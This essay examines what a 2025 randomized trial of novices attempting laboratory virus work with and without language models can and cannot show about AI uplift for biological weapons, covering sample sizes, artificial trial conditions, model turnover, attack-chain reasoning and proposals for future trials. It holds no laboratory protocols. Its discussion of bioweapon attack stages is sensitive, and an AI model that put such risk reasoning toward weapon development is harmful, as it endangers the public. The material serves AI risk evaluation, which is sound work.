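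Several skeptics hold roughly that position. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, says AI amplifies expertise but doesn't replace it, according to Playtech's *AI ar putea schimba regulile jocului în dezvoltarea armelor biologice*, a Romanian news article from October 2026. The cloning results fit this view for mid-2025 models, since an expert could have caught the mistakes. They support it less well as a general rule, because newer models make fewer mistakes.

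The trial's two senior authors also draw somewhat different lessons from it. Torres thinks the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Luca Righetti says the fact that any novices synthesized a virus shouldn't be dismissed. Nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, and five of those nine had no AI help, so Righetti's point is mainly a warning about what novices can do without AI.

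## What a novice trial cannot show

Torres and Righetti can draw different lessons from the same nine successes partly because the trial tested a narrower question than the one most people care about. This is a problem of external validity, which is how far a result applies to other people, tasks, settings and models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state what further evidence they would need before applying a result elsewhere.

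### Rare successes and unusual people

A trial learns about success by counting it, and a rare success gives it little to count. Suppose models raise the success rate from 5% to 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test and a 5% false-alarm rate, the number of people needed in each arm is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)²

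The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The first square root reflects how much the gap between the arms would vary by chance if both had a success rate of 7.5%, the average of 5% and 10%. The second reflects how much it would vary if the true rates were 5% and 10%. The result is (0.730 + 0.312)² ÷ 0.0025, or about 435 people per arm. The total of 870 is nearly six times as many as the 2025 trial had. A trial would need about 475 people per arm with Fisher's exact test, which Hong and colleagues used, or about 740 with the stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% that the guidelines recommend for novel claims.

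The same formula gives very different answers for other doublings:

| Success rate without and with LLMs | People needed per arm |
| --- | --- |
| 20% and 40% | 82 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

The planners of the 2025 trial expected something close to the first row, so about 75 people per arm looked like enough. No laboratory trial could be large enough for the bottom rows. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies in biology and other fields, and the studies discussed had a median of 110 participants.

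Researchers can partly address this by measuring progress through each step, as Hong and colleagues did, because many more people complete the early steps. But Active Site concedes that success at an individual task is less direct evidence of success at the whole sequence, and the LLM arm's early lead in cloning disappeared by the end.

A second problem, which a larger sample wouldn't fix, is that an average is a poor measure of what the most able or persistent person can do. Suppose the models make no difference to 99 people in 100, but raise the hundredth person's chance of finishing from 10% to 90%. The average success rate would rise by less than one percentage point, and an arm of 77 people would have a 46% chance of including no one of that kind. Paskov and colleagues warn that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behavior rather than on averages.

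Hong and colleagues found no sign that the models' benefit for cell culture varied with reasoning scores, earlier laboratory experience or earlier experience with LLMs. That is mildly reassuring, but a test like this can detect only large differences linked to common traits. It might be better to recruit for ability, for instance by admitting only novices who have already succeeded at cell culture without help. More of them would finish, so each participant would provide more information. The result would apply only to capable novices, but they may matter most.

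### Paid students in an equipped laboratory

The people whom biosecurity researchers worry about most won't enroll in a study, so every trial uses stand-ins. Romero-Severson and colleagues think a representative sample is probably impossible. The participants in the 2025 trial were mostly students, paid by the hour to work fixed hours in someone else's laboratory. Some of these conditions made success easier than it would be elsewhere, and others made it harder.

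A condition that raises or lowers success in both arms may leave the uplift, the gap between them, unchanged. The table therefore gives separate rough judgments about the success rate and the uplift, compared with a determined person working without a study's support. Nobody has run the trial both ways to check these judgments.

| Condition in the 2025 trial | Success rates probably | Measured uplift probably |
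| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment and materials supplied | too high | unclear |
| Separate tasks, with simplified cloning | too high | unclear |
| No help from other people | too low | too high |
| 156 hours in fixed sessions, no study at home | too low | unclear |
| Pay that didn't depend on success | too low | unclear |
| One four-hour course on using LLMs | too low in the LLM arm | too low |

Hong and colleagues concede that supplying the laboratory and splitting up the work limit what the trial can show. Participants practiced the stages separately and never combined them into one project. Even the nine who finished the core tasks therefore didn't show that they could set up a laboratory or run a whole project themselves.

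The ban on outside help, including email and forum posts, probably lowered success in both arms. But a chatbot is most valuable to someone with nobody to ask, so the ban may also have made the models look more useful than they would be to someone who could ask an acquaintance for help.

Time limits could bias the measured uplift in either direction. A deadline favors the LLM arm if models mainly speed people up, since the internet arm might catch up later. But it hides the eventual benefit if people lose weeks to bad advice and then recover. Righetti, writing for METR, says researchers don't yet know whether trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. The direction is also unclear from the table, where one condition raises measured uplift, one lowers it and four could do either.

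The artificial conditions helped keep the comparison fair. Both arms worked under the same rules, and most steps toward realism would make the comparison less fair. If participants could study at home, some of the internet arm would use chatbots there. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that people in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. A large bonus for success would make participants' motivation more like a determined attacker's, but it would also give the internet arm a reason to cheat. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that high pay may attract unusual volunteers, and that it mustn't be so high that people feel unable to refuse.

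A future trial could let both arms post on forums and consult experts, so that the LLM is the only difference between them. This would be clearly more realistic, but it would be hard to keep LLM help out of the control arm, because people who answer forum questions may use chatbots themselves.

### Results that arrive late

Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of the 2025 trial, according to METR. Participants could use two of them, both near the end. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, when companies were already selling even newer models.

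Paskov and colleagues explain that if a model changes during a trial, the comparison between the arms remains valid as long as everyone in the LLM arm gets the new model at the same time. But the result then measures the effect of access to a changing set of models over one summer, and nobody can attribute it to a particular model. Unannounced changes are worse. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity study, saw a model begin to refuse more requests under the same name, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study.

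People may also get better at using a model with practice. An interviewee at an AI company expected a complete beginner to get little from a chatbot, but thought the same person might do well after six months of learning to use it. Another complained that studies confuse how well people use a model now with how well they'll use it in a few years if a company releases it. Later use matters more for a decision about release, but a trial run at launch can only measure current use. Other companies may also build tools around a model, and Hong and colleagues mention that biology-specific systems and laboratory automation could make LLMs more useful than they were in the trial.

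A trial's result stays useful much longer if it was positive. If mid-2025 models had clearly helped novices, newer ones would very likely help at least as much, unless they refused more often. But each new model could overturn a finding of little or no benefit. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made some of the mistakes that had derailed the cloning task, so the 2025 result is already weak evidence about current models.

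The internet arm's results should last longer. Active Site presents them as a baseline for later trials, which will need a fixed one because the ordinary internet now includes more and more AI. Suppose a trial in 2028 lets its internet arm read AI-written search answers, and 15% of that arm finishes, compared with 20% of people using the newest model. The risk ratio would be only 1.3, even though 20% is three times the 6.6% who finished without AI in 2025. An interviewee said that people might not notice such a gradual rise. Future trials can make it visible by reporting success rates for both arms and keeping one arm free of AI, though firewalls will have to block more of the web each year.

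### From a laboratory task to an attack

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of stages from a harmful intention, through producing and testing a live agent, to releasing it. The laboratory trial covered part of one stage, with a harmless virus. It did not measure whether anyone wanted to cause harm, could obtain what they needed without a study's help, or could manage the later stages.

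A 5% success rate in the trial applies only to the laboratory work, and an attack also requires success at other stages. Suppose someone who intends harm has a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work and a 10% chance at each of three other stages. The overall chance is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 20,000, which is a thousandth of the laboratory figure. If a model doubles the chance of success in the laboratory and changes nothing else, the overall chance also doubles, to one in 10,000.

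These numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes the stages are independent. They probably aren't, since a person capable enough to finish the laboratory work is likely to be better than average at the other stages too. Models might also help at stages the trial left out, in which case the laboratory result alone would understate their effect.

Peppin and colleagues want researchers to analyze the whole chain instead of concentrating on what models know. That is good advice. Their claim that the LLMs of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk is harder to accept, because it relies heavily on RAND's and OpenAI's 2024 studies, which were too small to rule out moderate effects. Several of the researchers also worked for companies that develop language models.

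A trial of one stage can show a limit on the whole chain. If a person has to do the laboratory work alone and rarely can, they will rarely complete the chain, however easy the other stages are. This limit holds only for people who follow the route the trial tested. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on all the others.

Trials have to use a harmless task. Romero-Severson and colleagues rank safety first among the requirements for a test task, and insist that even a likely mistake must not produce anything hazardous. It is unclear how well performance on a harmless task predicts performance on a dangerous one. Most of the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed thought that success in the trial would correlate strongly with the ability to construct influenza virus. This is reasonable, since many of the basic skills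 overlap, but it is an opinion from people who had mostly misjudged the trial itself, and nobody can ethically check it by having novices try to construct the virus.

### Novices or trained people

Some critics think uplift trials study the wrong people. People with biology training know what to ask a model and can spot a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. The critics argue that regulators who wait until novices clearly benefit will get the warning too late. Two past cases give this view some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training in science, and American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior biodefense researcher.

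The novices' failures at cloning also fit the argument that trained people gain more from the models, but that isn't certain. Trained people can already do much of the work, so they have less room to improve, and the models may mostly save them time.

One reason to study novices is that they far outnumber trained people. Suppose there are 1,000 untrained people for every trained one, and the same tiny share of each group wants to cause harm. Trained people would then account for most successful attacks only if a trained attacker was more than 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a novice. If a trained attacker had a 20% chance, a novice's chance would have to be below 0.02%. But no trial of affordable size could distinguish 0.02% from zero.

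Righetti defends the trial on different grounds, arguing that it established how much novices can do without AI. Before the trial, different groups' median forecasts for the internet arm ranged from 8% to 30%. The trial's 95% interval for the true rate is about 3% to 14%. This settles the largest part of the disagreement, at least for this kind of novice with eight weeks and a supplied laboratory. A trial of experts would have left the question open, and anyone interpreting a larger effect in future will need the answer.

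Novices and experts both deserve study, and Righetti also wants researchers to start piloting trials of expert uplift now. These trials are harder to run. Experts are scarce and busy, as Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists show, where one arm had only six people. Success is also difficult to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight because it is more likely to produce something dangerous.

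Experts also differ from one another far more than novices do. They include both postdoctoral researchers and professors with 20 years in virology, and if a small trial happened to put the professors in one arm, the effect of their experience could be mistaken for an effect of the LLM. A crossover design avoids this by having each person do one task with an LLM and a similar task without it, in random order. If a person's results on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.8, the crossover needs only about a tenth as many people as a trial with separate arms. This reduction depends on the two tasks being equally hard and not teaching the same lesson. A biologist who learns a useful trick from the model on the first task will still know it on the second, without the model, which would make the model look less helpful than it was.

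### Judging forecasters by one trial

The 2025 trial alone can't show whether the superforecasters' predictions were more accurate because of skill or because of a general skepticism about AI that happened to be right this time.

Repeated trials could help separate these explanations. If two groups were equally good at predicting results and the trials were independent, a given group would predict better in all five of five trials only about 3% of the time. At two trials a year, five would take two and a half years, but repeats of one design aren't truly independent, so it would probably take longer. Some of the trials would also have to find large effects, because otherwise a skeptic could do better every time by predicting no effect.

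Experts may also have misjudged the trial's design rather than novices' abilities. A virologist who predicted that 30% would finish might have been right if the students had been given six months, or someone to ask for help.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the trial's planners knew the design better than anyone and their assumptions were further off than the median forecast. But those assumptions may not have been pure predictions. Planners choose them partly to decide how many people to recruit, and optimistic assumptions keep a trial affordable by lowering that number.

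Future surveys could test this explanation with little extra effort. Researchers could show forecasters the pilot results, have them predict each task separately, and ask how their answers would change if participants had six months or a teacher. A forecaster who predicts the individual tasks accurately but whose eight-week forecast is too high has probably misjudged the trial's design.

### Proposals for future trials

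Righetti mainly proposes running large trials on a schedule separate from model releases, perhaps twice a year at first, because a company typically has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Each trial would cover several models. Companies would keep using benchmarks for individual releases, and the trials would check whether high benchmark scores still go with better performance by people using the models. Romero-Severson and colleagues reach a similar division of labor. They doubt that trials are viable for every release and want to use the findings of a few large ones to develop quicker tests.

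The proposal depends on companies being able to reverse their decisions. If a trial shows that a model needs stronger safeguards, its developer can add them, provided the model runs on the developer's own computers. Righetti accepts that this reasoning fails for releases that nobody can undo, such as models that anyone can download. It also fails if a few months of higher risk would be intolerable.

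Righetti considers the trial's $1.9 million cost comparable to that of leading biology benchmarks, citing $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. The comparison is a little generous, since the trial cost nearly five times as much as the Virology Capabilities Test, and researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model for very little money. Righetti responds that models now beat most benchmarks within months, after which researchers can no longer use them to show that a model is safe. Two trials a year at the 2025 price would cost $3.8 million, which AI companies could pay jointly or government institutes could cover. Righetti thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, especially people who can run daily operations.

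Two trials a year of the same size would still miss a rise from 5% to 10% most of the time. A trial with 870 people would cost about $11 million if the cost rose in proportion to the number of participants, but it would probably cost less because many of the costs are fixed. Righetti also mentions a continuous trial, which would recruit participants as new models appear. That could gradually build up a large sample, but researchers would have to combine results from different models to use it.

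Righetti also recommends recording forecasts before the results are known. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested also asking experts and decision-makers beforehand what each possible result would imply for the real world. Parry and colleagues did some of this when they asked how different results would change forecasts of outbreak risk. AI companies could publish in advance the success rate at which they would strengthen safeguards. This would make it harder for them to move a threshold after seeing the data, as Anthropic did between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

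Righetti wants companies to build and test those safeguards before any trial shows a need for them, because the filters that block dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Claude Opus 4 had been available for almost nine months when Hong and colleagues published their results. If they had found a large effect, a company that only then started work on its filters would have been very late.
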